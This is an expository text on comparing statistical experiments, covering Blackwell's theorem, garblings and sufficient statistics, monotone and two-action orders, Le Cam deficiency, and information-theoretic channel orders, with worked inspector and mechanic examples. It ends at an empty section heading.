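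It is easier to check whether B is a garbling of A when A has as many observations as there are states and none of A's posteriors is a weighted combination of the others. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) shows that B is then a garbling of A exactly when each of B's posteriors is a weighted average of A's. With three states, A's posteriors are the corners of a triangle, and B's must all lie inside it. The position of each of B's posteriors determines the weights on the corners, and these weights determine the garbling. With two states, the condition is Blackwell's rule about intervals.

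The shortcut can fail when A has more observations than there are states, as an example by Bertschinger and Rauh shows. A machine has one of three equally likely faults. Test A identifies the fault half of the time and otherwise gives no result. Test B always rules out one of the two wrong faults, picked at random. Each of B's posteriors gives probability 1/2 to two faults, so it is an average of two posteriors that A produces when it identifies a fault. But when A gives no result, anyone using it to imitate B has to rule out a fault blindly and will sometimes rule out the true one, which B never does.

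Suppose a mechanic must throw away one of three spare parts, each of which repairs a different fault. She earns 1 if she didn't need the part and loses 5 if she did. With B, she throws away the part for the fault that the test ruled out and always earns 1. With A, she earns 1 when the test identifies the fault and has an expected payoff of −1 when it gives no result, for an average of 0. (Bertschinger and Rauh's paper gives this average as −2, which appears to be a slip.) Yet A is worth at least as much as B in every problem with only two actions, so the ranking can change when we restrict the class of problems.

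### Which summaries lose nothing

A representation is always a garbling of the observations behind it, because it depends on the state only through them, so keeping only the representation never raises the value in any decision problem. By Blackwell's theorem, it also never lowers the value if and only if the observations are a garbling of the representation. Van Rooyen defines a sufficient statistic by this condition. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) likewise treats sufficiency as the special case of Blackwell's comparison in which one experiment is a function of the other.

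This definition agrees with the one in terms of posteriors. If a representation preserves the posterior, the decision-maker can still choose the same optimal actions. Blackwell proved the stronger result that someone who learns only the posterior under equal prior probabilities can attain every list of expected losses that the full observations allow.

The converse follows from log loss alone, since a representation that loses no value under log loss must preserve the posterior. So if every state has positive prior probability, a representation loses no value in any decision problem exactly when it is a sufficient statistic. For the inspector with three balanced tests, this means keeping the number of positives, not just one of the yes-or-no notes.

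The Blackwell order compares experiments as alternatives, so we can't use it to decide whether to add one to the other. Börgers separates these questions because the second depends on how the observations of the two experiments are related, which we can't learn from their separate tables. For example, a second balanced test ranks equal to the first in the Blackwell order. If its errors are independent of the first test's, two positives raise the probability of a fault to 0.94, and the value in the costly repair problem rises from 0 to 0.14. If the second result is a copy of the first, it adds nothing. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a representation, because we know how it was made from the observations.

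### In what sense this requires a model

A decision-maker who must be ready for any payoffs has to keep all the information that affects the probabilities of the states. This is the clearest sense in which good decisions require a model. Conant and Ashby's sense is less demanding, because a fixed table of actions can meet it.

But "model" here means only enough information to work out beliefs about the states that affect payoffs. The inspector's count of positives doesn't tell her how the machine works, why it broke, how the test detects a fault, or what error rates she needs to turn the count into a probability. She could keep the error rates separately, or someone else could use them to write her a new table of actions whenever the payoffs change.

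Which details are irrelevant depends on the list of states. If the inspector might later have to decide which part to replace, she would need a separate state for each broken part instead of the single state "faulty", and a record that is sufficient for "faulty or sound" might no longer be sufficient. "Every decision problem" in the theorem covers all payoffs that depend on the listed states, and no others.

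### Most experiments have no ranking

The order ranks one experiment above another only if it is at least as good for every decision problem, so it often leaves two experiments unranked. Blackwell gave an extreme example with three states. One test comes up positive with probability 0 in the first state, 1/2 in the second and 1 in the third. Another has probabilities of, say, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52, and so is almost useless. Yet the first test does not rank above the second, because garbling the first test always leaves the middle probability exactly halfway between the other two, and 0.50 is not halfway between 0.49 and 0.52.

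If the three states start out equally likely, the first test leaves the probability of the second state at 1/3 whatever the result, while the weak test moves it to 0.331 or 0.336. The weak test is therefore better for someone deciding whether to take a bet that is worthwhile only if the second state's probability is above 0.335. Few real decisions depend on such a bet, which is one reason to look for rankings over narrower classes of problems.

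Two experiments that can't be ranked on a single run can sometimes be ranked when both are repeated. If A ranks above B, then any number of independent runs of A ranks above the same number of runs of B. Blackwell asked whether the reverse holds, and Tamuz reports that Stein found it does not: two runs of A can rank above two runs of B even when one run of A does not rank above one run of B. The balanced and one-sided tests, though, can't be ranked however many times both are repeated. Only the one-sided test can prove a fault, but n negatives in a row divide the odds of a fault by 4ⁿ with the balanced test and only 2ⁿ with the one-sided test.

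When two experiments have no ranking, we might still hope to find the weakest experiment that stands above both and the strongest that stands below both. An order in which any two items have such bounds is called a lattice. With two states, the Blackwell order is one. For the balanced and one-sided tests, the weakest experiment above both has three possible results:

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
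|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sound | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Merging results 1 and 2 gives the balanced test, and merging results 2 and 3 gives the one-sided test. The strongest experiment below both comes up positive for 4/7 of faulty machines and 1/7 of sound ones, with a posterior probability of a fault of 0.8 after a positive result and 1/3 after a negative one.

Bertschinger and Rauh showed that this fails with three or more states. In their example, the three states form a circle. One experiment's outcome is the true state with probability 2/3 and the next state round the circle with probability 1/3. The other experiment reverses these probabilities. Each rule for choosing "yes" or "no" based on an experiment's outcome gives a probability of "yes" in each of the three states, and these three probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a cube. For each experiment, the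 points for all such rules fill a solid called a zonotope. Each face of a zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

The solid for any experiment below both must lie inside the overlap of their two solids. Each point in the overlap also corresponds to a yes-or-no experiment below both, so the solid for the strongest such experiment would have to fill the overlap. But the overlap has triangular faces, which are not symmetric about their centres as the faces of an experiment's solid must be, so no experiment's solid can fill it. Therefore no single experiment captures all the information the two have in common. By a similar argument, some collections of experiments have no weakest experiment above them all, so there may be no least informative record that could replace any of several sources.

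### What the theorem assumes about the decision-maker

The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximizes expected payoff and knows the prior and the probabilities in the experiment's table. Someone who misjudges a test's error rates can lose by relying on it, and may do better with a weaker test they understand. The theorem also ignores the resources needed to run an experiment or remember its results. Teams whose members know different things need a separate analysis.

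To know the table, the decision-maker must know which experiment produced the observation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the inspector receives a result from the balanced test or the one-sided test. If nobody tells her which, she effectively has a single test whose table is the average of the two. It comes up positive for 65% of faulty machines and 10% of sound ones. A positive result raises the probability of a fault to 0.867, which is too low to justify a costly repair, so the value in the costly-repair problem is 0. If she knew the source, she could repair after a positive on the one-sided test, and the value would be 0.125. In the guessing problem, the value is 0.775 whether or not she knows the source.

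In *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) studied how much extra data can make up for not knowing the source, as when someone sees an average rating instead of the individual reviews. They considered two states and sources that each send one of two signals and don't point the wrong way on average. If the average source is at least a distance ε from being useless, a person who doesn't know the sources needs at most a constant multiple of 1/ε times as many signals to be at least as well informed, in Blackwell's sense, as someone who does. The disadvantage is greatest when a few sources reveal the state perfectly and the rest are pure noise, because someone who knows the sources then needs only one good signal, which others can't easily tell from the noise.

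## Rankings for restricted classes of decisions

Blackwell's theorem leaves many pairs of experiments unranked because a single peculiar decision problem can prevent a ranking. If we leave out problems that a decision-maker will never face, we can rank more pairs, and she may be able to keep less of what she observes.

Suppose the inspector with three balanced tests always chooses between repairing a machine and leaving it alone, and that repair gains 1 if the machine is faulty and loses L if it is sound. If L is always between 0.25 and 4, she only needs to know whether most of the results were positive. If L is always between 4 and 64, she only needs to know whether all three were positive. If L could be anything from 0.25 to 64, she must distinguish three positives, two positives and fewer than two, which is one category fewer than the full count.

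### Monotone problems

In many decisions, a higher state calls for a higher action. For example, a shop should order more stock when demand is higher. In 1988 the statistician Erich Lehmann proposed a ranking for these "monotone" problems. It compares experiments that have the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that the higher an observation is, the more it favours higher states over lower ones.

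Write F(x | s) for the probability that experiment A's observation is at most x in state s, and G(y | s) for the corresponding probability under experiment B. As Chen (2025), in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, states Lehmann's condition, A is more "accurate" than B if, for every y,

F⁻¹(G(y | s) | s) does not fall as s rises.

The test matches an observation y from B to the observation from A that has the same percentile in state s. With y held fixed, the matching observation must not decrease as the state increases.

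Suppose two instruments measure an unknown quantity s. The first instrument's error is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, and the second's between −0.75 and 0.75. A reading y on the second instrument has the same percentile as a reading of s + (y − s)/1.5 = (2/3)y + (1/3)s on the first. For fixed y, this matching reading rises with s, so the first instrument is more accurate and is worth at least as much in every monotone problem.

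Yet the second instrument's readings are not a garbling of the first's. Renou and Venel (2023), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, credit Lehmann with this result and use error ranges in the same ratio. By Blackwell's theorem, there must be a decision problem in which the second instrument is better. One such problem is a bet on whether the first digit of s after the decimal point is below 5, when s is equally likely to be anywhere in a very long range of positive numbers. A reading from the first instrument narrows s down to an interval of length 1. Exactly half of any such interval has a digit below 5, so the bettor wins half the time. The second instrument leaves an interval of length 1.5, which usually contains more of one kind of number than the other, so the bettor can win 7/12 of the time, or about 58%. This bet is not monotone, because the right answer keeps alternating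 as s rises.

Kim (2023, *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems*) explains accuracy through a looser kind of garbling. The noise in a "monotone quasi-garbling" may depend on the state, but must tend to push observations down in higher states and up in lower ones. Kim proves that, for experiments with the monotone likelihood ratio property, B is a monotone quasi-garbling of A exactly when A is more accurate than B. In the instrument example, the formula y = 1.5x − 0.5s turns a reading x from the first instrument into one with the second instrument's error distribution, and the −0.5s term pushes the reading down as the state s rises.

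Using this formula requires knowing s, but it helps explain why the first instrument is better. Suppose someone with the second instrument takes the higher of two actions whenever y is above a cutoff. For a given x, the converted reading is above the cutoff only if s is below some value c. Imitating this rule therefore means taking the high action in low states and the low action in high states, which is backwards. If the high action is right everywhere above c, taking it whatever s is does at least as well as the imitation. If not, the low action is right everywhere below c, so taking that one whatever s is does at least as well. Either way, someone with the first instrument can at least match the imitation without knowing s.

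In 2009 Quah and Strulovici showed that Lehmann's result also holds for payoffs with an "interval dominance" property, which means that if the highest action in a range is the best in that range, it remains the best there when the state rises. Kim extended the result to actions that are not single numbers, such as a seller's menu of quantities and prices.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022), in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*, studied comparisons without the monotone likelihood ratio property when there are three ordered states and A has two possible results. If A has the property, it ranks above B in all interval-dominance problems exactly when, for each pair of neighbouring states, the likelihood ratio of each of B's results lies between the ratios of A's two results. This holds even if B lacks the property.

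This settles Blackwell's example, in which garbling could not rank a good test (positive with probability 0, 0.50 and 1 in the three states) above a weak one (0.49, 0.50 and 0.52). A positive result on the good test doubles the odds of state 3 against state 2, and a negative result reduces them to zero. The weak test multiplies these odds by only 1.04 or 0.96. The good test also moves the odds of state 2 against state 1 much more than the weak test does, so it ranks higher. The weak test was better only for bets on the middle state, which are not monotone.

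If A lacks the property, it ranks above B for monotone problems only if B is a garbling of A, so restricting attention to these problems gains nothing. Di Tillio and colleagues give the example of a firm deciding how much to invest when its profits depend on the next parliament. Its profits are lowest if the left dominates, higher if the right does, and highest if the parliament is centrist. An opinion poll, however, follows the order left, centre, right. Suppose the three outcomes are equally likely, and the poll comes out "right-leaning" with probability 0.2 if the parliament will be left-dominated, 0.5 if centrist and 0.8 if right-dominated. A project earns 2 under a centrist parliament and loses 1 under either of the others. Its expected return is zero after either poll result, so the poll is worthless for this decision. Even very weak evidence about whether the parliament will be centrist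 would be worth more.

### Problems with few actions

Blackwell also compared experiments using only problems with at most k actions. With two states, this gives the same ranking as comparing them in all problems. With more states, the ranking can become stricter as k grows, until k reaches the number of observations B can produce. From then on it is the Blackwell order, because, as Bertschinger and Rauh point out, a fixed rule for acting on B's observations can't use more actions than there are observations. In the mechanic example, test A identified the fault half the time and test B always ruled out one wrong fault. B has three possible observations, so its advantage appeared only when the mechanic had to choose among three spare parts.

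Chen found a condition for the two-action case. When there are only two actions, a and b, the decision depends on a single number, the difference between their expected payoffs:

d = Σₛ p(s) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)],

where p is the posterior. The value of an experiment is the expected payoff of always taking b plus the average of max(d, 0). A is therefore worth at least as much as B in every two-action problem exactly when, for any weights on the states, the weighted sum of the posterior probabilities is at least as spread out under A. Statisticians call this the "linear convex order". The Blackwell order is stricter because it also compares averages of convex functions that do not reduce to one weighted sum. For the mechanic, an action that gains 1 under two of the faults and loses 1 under the third, with the option of doing nothing, has a value of 0.5 with test A and 0.33 with test B.

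The same ranking applies to larger problems that we can split into two-action ones. For example, estimating a quantity under squared error is equivalent to deciding, for every number t, whether to bet that the quantity is above t. Chen shows that a problem splits in this way if its actions can be arranged in an order where, whatever the decision-maker believes, the expected payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. The mechanic can't arrange her three choices this way, because whichever part she puts in the middle might be the worst one to throw away.

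For monotone two-action problems, it is enough to compare how spread out the posterior mean of the state is under every prior. This "posterior-mean order" agrees with Lehmann's when both experiments have the monotone likelihood ratio property, but it is also defined for experiments without that property.

These classes rank more pairs of experiments, but a decision-maker must still keep a sufficient statistic. If two observations lead to different posteriors, the probability of "s or higher" differs for some state s, say 0.3 after one observation and 0.5 after the other. A bet on "s or higher" that is worthwhile only above 0.4 is a monotone problem with two actions, and someone who merges the observations will sometimes be wrong about whether to take it. A restriction saves memory only if it excludes some of these bets, as a limited range of repair losses does.

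### Guaranteeing a fraction of the value

Instead of restricting the problems, we can ask for less in each of them. We might require only that A provide at least a fixed fraction of B's gain over having no experiment. This is possible when B is a "weighted garbling" of A, which means that there are nonnegative numbers N(x, y), the same in every state, such that

B(y | s) = Σₓ A(x | s) N(x, y).

In an ordinary garbling, these numbers add up to 1 for each x. Here the totals can be higher or lower.

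Let c be the largest total of N(x, y) over y for any x. After observing x, a person with A can produce each imitation y with probability N(x, y)/c, and otherwise ignore x and act on her prior. In every state, she produces an imitation with probability 1/c, and the imitations have the same distribution as B's observations. She therefore gets at least 1/c of B's gain in any decision problem.

When the mechanic's test A identifies the fault, N is 1 for each of the two observations that rule out a wrong fault, so the total is 2. When A gives no result, the total is 0. A therefore guarantees at least half of B's gain. In the spare-parts problem A provides exactly half, because the mechanic's expected payoff is −1 without a test, 0 with A and 1 with B.

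With finitely many observations, B is a weighted garbling of A whenever each of B's posteriors is a weighted average of A's. Chen proves that this condition holds whenever A ranks above B in all two-action problems. A therefore also provides at least some fraction of B's gain in every other problem.

A "prior-free" ranking instead compares tests for a decision-maker who knows how often each result occurs but has no prior over the states, and who judges each action by its lowest expected payoff over all the mixtures of states consistent with those frequencies. Test A ranks at least as high as test B exactly when any two mixtures of states that give the same frequencies under A also give the same frequencies under B. Suppose an inspector tests a huge batch of machines, of which an unknown share f is faulty. The balanced test comes up positive for a share 0.2 + 0.6f of the machines and the one-sided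 test for 0.5f. The inspector can calculate f from either number, so the two tests tie. The 65% test ties with them too, because its errors average out over the batch. But this ranking is of no use for deciding which individual machines to repair.

### Many observations, or one decision many times

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, worked out, for two states, when repetition produces a ranking, so that n runs of A rank above n runs of B in all decision problems for every large enough n. Their condition uses Rényi divergences, which measure how much an experiment's observations differ between the true state s and the other state s′:

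Rₜ = [1/(t − 1)] log Σₓ P(x | s)ᵗ P(x | s′)¹⁻ᵗ.

A larger t gives more weight to observations that strongly favour the true state. At t = 1, where the formula is undefined, its limit is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The divergences of independent runs add up, so comparing two experiments by their divergences gives the same answer whether each is run once or n times.

Mu and colleagues proved that A ranks above B in large samples exactly when A has the higher divergence for every t above zero, whichever state is true. The theorem assumes that the evidence from a single observation has limited strength, and that A and B differ in the strongest evidence they can give for each state.

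In one of their examples, B is a coin that is fair in state 0 and lands heads with probability 0.63 in state 1. A produces a number x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely in state 0 and a probability density of 1/2 + x in state 1. With equal priors, someone guessing the state after one run is right 56.5% of the time with the coin and 56.25% with A. But a number close to 1 from A raises the probability of state 1 to almost 0.6, while heads raises it only to 0.558, so neither experiment ranks above the other on one run. A has the higher divergences (at t = 1, with state 1 true, 0.062 bits compared with 0.049 for the coin), so with enough runs it is at least as good for every decision. It can be hard to predict how many runs are enough, since Mu and colleagues also found a pair of experiments that are ranked after two runs but not after three.

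For more than two states, they derived similar conditions that any large-sample ranking must meet, and conjectured that these were also enough. Liu disproved this with two tests for three states:

| Probability of a positive result | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Test B | 1/2 | 3/5 | 4/15 |

This pair meets all the conjectured conditions, yet n runs of A never rank above n runs of B. For any sequence of n results from A, the likelihood ratio of state 1 to state 0 multiplied by that of state 2 to state 0 is (16/25)ⁿ. If we plot the two ratios against each other, all of A's sequences therefore lie on one curve that bends upwards. A run of n positives on B lies on the same curve. If n runs of B were a garbling of n runs of A, B's point would be a weighted average of A's points. An average of different points on the curve lies above it, so B's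 point would have to coincide with one of A's. But its first ratio is 6ⁿ/5ⁿ, while A's are all powers of two divided by 5ⁿ, and 6ⁿ is never a power of two.

A person may also make the same decision repeatedly while information arrives over time. Renou and Venel compare two sources for a choice made in two periods that count equally. The first source gives no information in period 1 and reveals the state in period 2. The second gives a signal in period 1 that is right with probability 7/12 and adds nothing later. The second source is more informative in period 1 but less informative by period 2, so comparing them period by period gives no ranking.

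Renou and Venel show that the ranking depends on the average. We can replace each source with a single experiment that picks a period at random, with probability equal to its weight, and reports the period and everything observed up to then. One source is worth at least as much as another in every such repeated problem exactly when its single experiment ranks at least as high in the Blackwell order. Here the first source becomes an experiment that reveals the state half of the time. By tossing a coin when it reveals nothing, a person can produce a signal that is right with probability 3/4, which is better than 7/12, so the first source ranks above the second. It would still do so if period 2 had only a sixth of the total weight, since the signal would then be right with probability 1/6 + (5/6)(1/2) = 7/12. This result requires that the state stay fixed, that actions and payoffs be the same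 in each period, and that actions not affect what the person observes. Renou and Venel also relax these conditions.

### Which classes have their own version of garbling

Blackwell's theorem describes one ranking in two ways, by payoffs and by garbling. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, determined which other rankings have two such descriptions. Their second description reverses the direction of garbling, ranking A at least as high as B when further information of a permitted kind could turn B's posteriors into A's.

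They proved that a ranking has both descriptions exactly when we can define it by a class of problems that is closed under taking maxima. A class is closed in this sense if, for any two problems in it, it also contains the problem of seeing the observation and then choosing which of the two to face. The class of all decision problems qualifies, since a choice between two decision problems is itself a decision problem.

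Choosing between two monotone problems after seeing an observation can create a problem that is not monotone. Suppose one problem has a single action that yields a payoff of 1 in the middle of three states and 0 in the others, and another has a single action that always yields 1/3. Both are monotone because they offer no choice. But choosing between them after seeing an observation amounts to deciding whether to bet on the middle state, which is not a monotone problem. Similarly, a choice between two two-action problems can involve more than two actions.

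Every decision problem is a choice among single-action problems of this kind, so any class that contains them all and is closed under taking maxima contains every decision problem. Yang and Yang conclude that, for people who update by Bayes' rule, the Blackwell order is the weakest ranking with both descriptions. For example, suppose a doctor may inform an insurer about a patient but must not change the insurer's probability of a genetic risk. The permitted messages define a stricter ranking with both descriptions, and the corresponding class includes all decision problems and some problems in which unrestricted information could do harm.

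Kim's monotone quasi-garbling describes Lehmann's ranking in terms of noise, but it does not contradict Yang and Yang's theorem. Its noise depends on the true state, whereas the information the theorem permits can depend only on the beliefs a person already holds.

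## What an imperfect representation loses, and why bits do not measure it

By Blackwell's theorem, a decision-maker who keeps less than a sufficient statistic loses value in some decision problem. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which might be too small to matter or might be most of what the observations were worth. In 1964 the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced the "deficiency", a number that measures the largest possible loss.

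### Le Cam's deficiency

Suppose a person has experiment A and garbles its observations to imitate experiment B as closely as she can. In each state, we can measure her error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the imitation and the real B give to any set of observations. The deficiency of A relative to B is the smallest error she can guarantee in the worst state:

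δ(A, B) = min_M max_s ½ Σ_y | Σₓ A(x | s) M(y | x) − B(y | s) |,

where M runs over all garblings. It is zero exactly when B is a garbling of A. When two experiments have no ranking, both deficiencies are positive, and Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, points out that we can still say how much we lose by replacing either one with the other.

We can find both numbers by hand for the inspector's two tests. To imitate the one-sided test with the balanced one, she should report "positive" after half of the positives and none of the negatives. Faulty machines are then reported positive with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, and sound ones with probability 0.1 instead of 0. Reporting more positives would increase the error for sound machines, and reporting fewer would increase it for faulty ones, so the deficiency is 0.10.

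To imitate the balanced test with the one-sided one, she should report "positive" after every positive result and after a third of the negative results. She then reports "positive" for faulty machines with probability 0.667 instead of 0.8, and for sound machines with probability 0.333 instead of 0.2. Both probabilities are off by about 0.133, which is the deficiency.

### From imitation errors to lost value

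Le Cam's "randomization criterion" translates these errors into payoffs. Let R be the payoff range, meaning the largest difference between the payoffs of two actions in the same state. The deficiency of A relative to B is at most ε exactly when, in every decision problem and for every rule that uses B, some rule that uses A has an expected payoff at most εR lower in each state. It follows that

value of B − value of A ≤ R δ(A, B),

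whatever the prior.

In one direction of the proof, a person with A again invents observations, this time to imitate B, and applies the rule designed for B. The probabilities of her actions differ from those under B by at most δ in total variation, so her expected payoff is at most δR lower.

The proof of the other direction uses a zero-sum game like the one in Börgers's proof of Blackwell's theorem, except that payoffs now lie between 0 and 1 and the player who sets them also picks the state. That player's best mixed strategy gives a prior and a table of payoffs, which together define a decision problem. By the minimax theorem, every garbling of A does at least δ worse than B in that problem.

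For the two tests, the guessing problem attains both bounds if we change the prior:

| Prior probability of a fault | Value of the balanced test | Value of the one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.80 | 0.667 |

The balanced test falls short by 0.10 in the first row, and the one-sided test by 0.133 in the last. At the original prior of 1/2, the one-sided test falls short by only 0.05. In the costly repair problem the payoff range is 9, so the criterion allows the balanced test to fall short by up to 0.90, but it falls short by 0.25.

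Anyone who knows the prior can get a tighter bound by averaging the imitation error over the states instead of taking the worst one. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2014), in *Le Cam meets LeCun*, show that the smallest such average over all garblings equals the largest possible loss of value at that prior. The average and worst-state errors can differ greatly if some states are rare. Li and Shen prove that, for states that share a representation, the lowest achievable average regret is at most the lowest achievable worst-state regret, and at least that worst-state regret times the probability of the rarest state in the group.

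Deficiency also measures what a representation loses. Suppose the inspector runs three balanced tests and records only whether most were positive. When most were, her best imitation of the full count is to report three positives with probability 0.52, two with probability 0.42 and one with probability 0.06. When most were negative, she uses the same probabilities for the number of negatives. For a faulty machine, she then reports zero positives with probability 0.054, whereas the full count is zero with probability 0.008. Zero is the only count she reports too often, so the deficiency is the difference, 0.046.

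The majority note loses nothing in the guessing problem at a prior of 1/2. But if only 10.4% of machines are faulty, a person with the note can do no better than always guessing "sound", which is right 89.6% of the time, while a person with the full count is right 94.2% of the time, a difference of 0.046. A representation with a small deficiency therefore approximates the "model" a decision-maker needs to be ready for any payoffs, as long as the payoffs are not too large.

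Mariucci notes that statisticians rarely calculate deficiency exactly outside small examples. They more often use upper bounds to show that two experiments become interchangeable as the data grow. They can then solve a problem in the simpler experiment and transfer the solution to the other. *A quantum version of randomization criterion* (2010) also defines a deficiency for problems with at most k actions, which suits a decision-maker with few options.

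### Why bits give a different ranking

We can't measure a representation's quality by the number of bits it carries about the state, as the two tests show. With a prior of 1/2, the balanced test leaves an entropy of 0.722 bits whatever its result, so it carries 0.278 bits about the fault. The one-sided test leaves no entropy after a positive result and 0.918 bits after a negative one, which has probability 0.75. It therefore carries 1 − 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.311 bits. Yet the balanced test is better for guessing, with a 0.80 probability of a correct guess against 0.75 for the one-sided test.

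Mutual information is the gain from an experiment in one decision problem, that of reporting probabilities under log loss. Van Rooyen and Williamson note that the gain in any other problem is also a measure of information, with a different convex function in place of the one that defines entropy. These measures differ because they give different weight to the same change in probability. Under log loss, raising a probability from 0.8 to 1 brings a large gain, since it removes 0.722 bits of uncertainty. In the guessing problem, the same change raises the chance of being right by only 0.2.

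### Asking for more bits under every prior

We might hope to repair the ranking by asking for more bits under every prior, not just one. Information theorists, who call an experiment a "channel", have two orders of this kind, which Körner and Marton introduced in the 1970s. *Universal Polar Codes for More Capable and Less Noisy Channels and Sources* (2013) sets out the definitions:

- A is "more capable" than B if A's observation carries at least as much information as B's about the state, under every prior.
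- A is "less noisy" than B if the same holds for information about any variable U that is related to the observations only through the state.

If B is a garbling of A, then A is less noisy than B, by the data-processing inequality. If A is less noisy than B, then A is more capable than B, because U can be the state itself. Neither implication works in reverse. Even the weakest of these orders, "more capable", does not rank the inspector's two tests, since the balanced test carries 0.182 bits and the one-sided test 0.171 when the prior probability of a fault is 0.8.

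An "all-or-nothing" test, which reveals the state with some probability and otherwise gives no result, shows how the orders come apart. This table compares three such tests with the balanced test, at a prior of 1/2:

| Test | Bits about the fault | Value in the guessing problem | Highest order in which it stands above the balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the state 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.80 | Blackwell |
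| Reveals the state 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.70 | Less noisy |
| Reveals the state 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.65 | More capable |
| Balanced test | 0.278 | 0.80 | |

Tossing a coin whenever the 60% test gives no result reproduces the balanced test exactly. The 40% test carries more information about the fault, and about everything related to it, than the balanced test does, but it is worth less to someone who has to guess.

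The 30% test isn't less noisy than the balanced test because it can give less information about a machine's supplier. Suppose the machines come equally often from two suppliers, one with 60% faulty machines and the other with 40%. Knowing whether a machine is faulty gives 0.029 bits about its supplier. The all-or-nothing test passes on 30% of that, or 0.0087 bits, while the balanced test passes on 0.0104. In general, the balanced test passes on at most 36% of the information that a machine's state gives about any such variable, so an all-or-nothing test is less noisy than it if it reveals the state at least 36% of the time.

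These orders are useful for studying communication, where requiring a garbling is often too strict. *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison* (2024) defines approximate versions, in which B may carry up to η bits more than A. The allowance η resembles a deficiency but is measured in bits, so it does not limit the loss of value in the same way.

*Degradable channels, less noisy channels, and quantum statistical morphisms* (2015) shows that the less noisy order agrees with Blackwell's if Shannon's entropy is replaced with "min-entropy", which depends only on the probability of guessing a variable correctly. A then stands above B in the Blackwell order exactly when A is at least as good as B for guessing every variable U related to the observations through the state. So the original two orders disagree because the less noisy order measures uncertainty by Shannon's entropy,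 not because it compares too few variables.

### Merging states can reverse a comparison

Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) show in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that simplifying the list of states before comparing two sources of information can give the wrong answer, even if the simplified list distinguishes everything that matters for choosing the best action.

Their example is abstract, but we can restate it in terms of a mechanic with a stopped machine. The machine is beyond repair with probability 3/8, needs cleaning with probability 3/8 and needs a new part with probability 1/4. The mechanic has time for one repair and earns 1 if it works. She can use one of two tests:

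| | First test: probability of a positive | Second test: probability of a positive |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond repair | 1/3 | 0 |
| Needs cleaning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Needs a new part | 1 | 1 |

Merging the first two states into "the part is fine" makes the two tests look identical, because each then comes up positive for 1/3 of machines with a good part and for all machines that need a new one. The merge seems harmless because the mechanic would know what to do if she knew whether the machine needed a new part. She would replace the part if it did and clean the machine otherwise, since nothing helps a machine that is beyond repair.

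But the two tests have different values. With either test, the mechanic can replace the part after a positive result and clean the machine after a negative one. Replacing the part works for all the machines that need a new one, which contributes 1/4 to the value. With the first test, cleaning works for 2/3 of the machines that need it, which adds another 1/4 and gives a value of 1/2. With the second test, it works for only 1/3 of them, and the value is 3/8. Both tests give equally many false alarms about the part, but a false alarm lowers the value only when the machine needs cleaning, because the mechanic then misses a repair. This happens with all of the second test's false alarms but only half of the first's, since the other half are for machines that are beyond repair.

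Adding a little noise to the first test makes it strictly worse than the second for every decision about the merged states, but it remains better for choosing a repair. It is better for that choice even though it carries only 0.311 bits about the three states, while the second test carries 0.656.

Rauh and colleagues state that ignoring distinctions between states in this way always produces a less capable test. This is true at the prior used for the merging, but not at every prior. If the mechanic knows the machine is repairable and the two repairs are equally likely to be right, the first test carries 0.459 bits and the second 0.191.

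### What bits can guarantee

Bits can't rank two unrelated experiments, but they do limit what a representation loses compared with the observations it came from. Let X be the observations and T the representation. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, show that

value of X − value of T ≤ R √( ½ [I(S; X) − I(S; T)] ),

where R is the payoff range and the information is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. The term in square brackets is the information about the state that the representation discards.

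The proof again uses invented observations:

1. A person who kept only T draws an imaginary observation at random from those that could have produced T, with the appropriate probabilities. She then takes the action that would be best after that observation.
2. Given T, her imaginary observation has the same distribution as the real one, but it is independent of the state. The lost payoff is therefore at most R times the total variation distance between two joint distributions of state and observation, the real one and the one that makes them independent.
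3. Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is at most √(D/2), where D = Σ P log(P/Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats. For these two joint distributions, D is exactly the information that the observation adds about the state once T is known.
4. Averaging over the values of T gives the bound, because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average.

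The bound is nearly exact for weak evidence. One draw from the urn carries 0.020 nats, so forgetting it can lower the expected payoff by at most about 0.1003. The actual loss in guessing the urn is 0.1. A representation can therefore discard only 0.029 bits and lose a tenth of the payoff range. The bound is proportional to the square root of the discarded information, so halving the bound requires discarding a quarter as much.

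In other cases the bound is loose. The majority note discards 0.075 of the 0.594 bits that three balanced tests carry about the fault. This gives a bound of 0.16, more than three times the deficiency of 0.046, and in the original guessing problem the note loses no value. Once a representation discards 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, the bound is as large as the payoff range, which no loss can exceed anyway. Even then, the representation may be sufficient for the decision if the discarded bits only distinguish states that call for the same action.

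Only lost information about the state contributes to the bound. A camera image contains millions of bits, but discarding those unrelated to the state does not raise the bound. If a representation discards no information about the state, the bound is zero for every decision problem, as it should be for a sufficient statistic.

For an investor who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, Györfi and colleagues obtain a bound proportional to the discarded information, without the square root. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) replaces mutual information with related quantities, including one based on Rényi divergences, and gives tighter bounds in some numerical examples. These bounds also cover some unbounded losses, if very large losses are rare enough.

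### Training with deficiency

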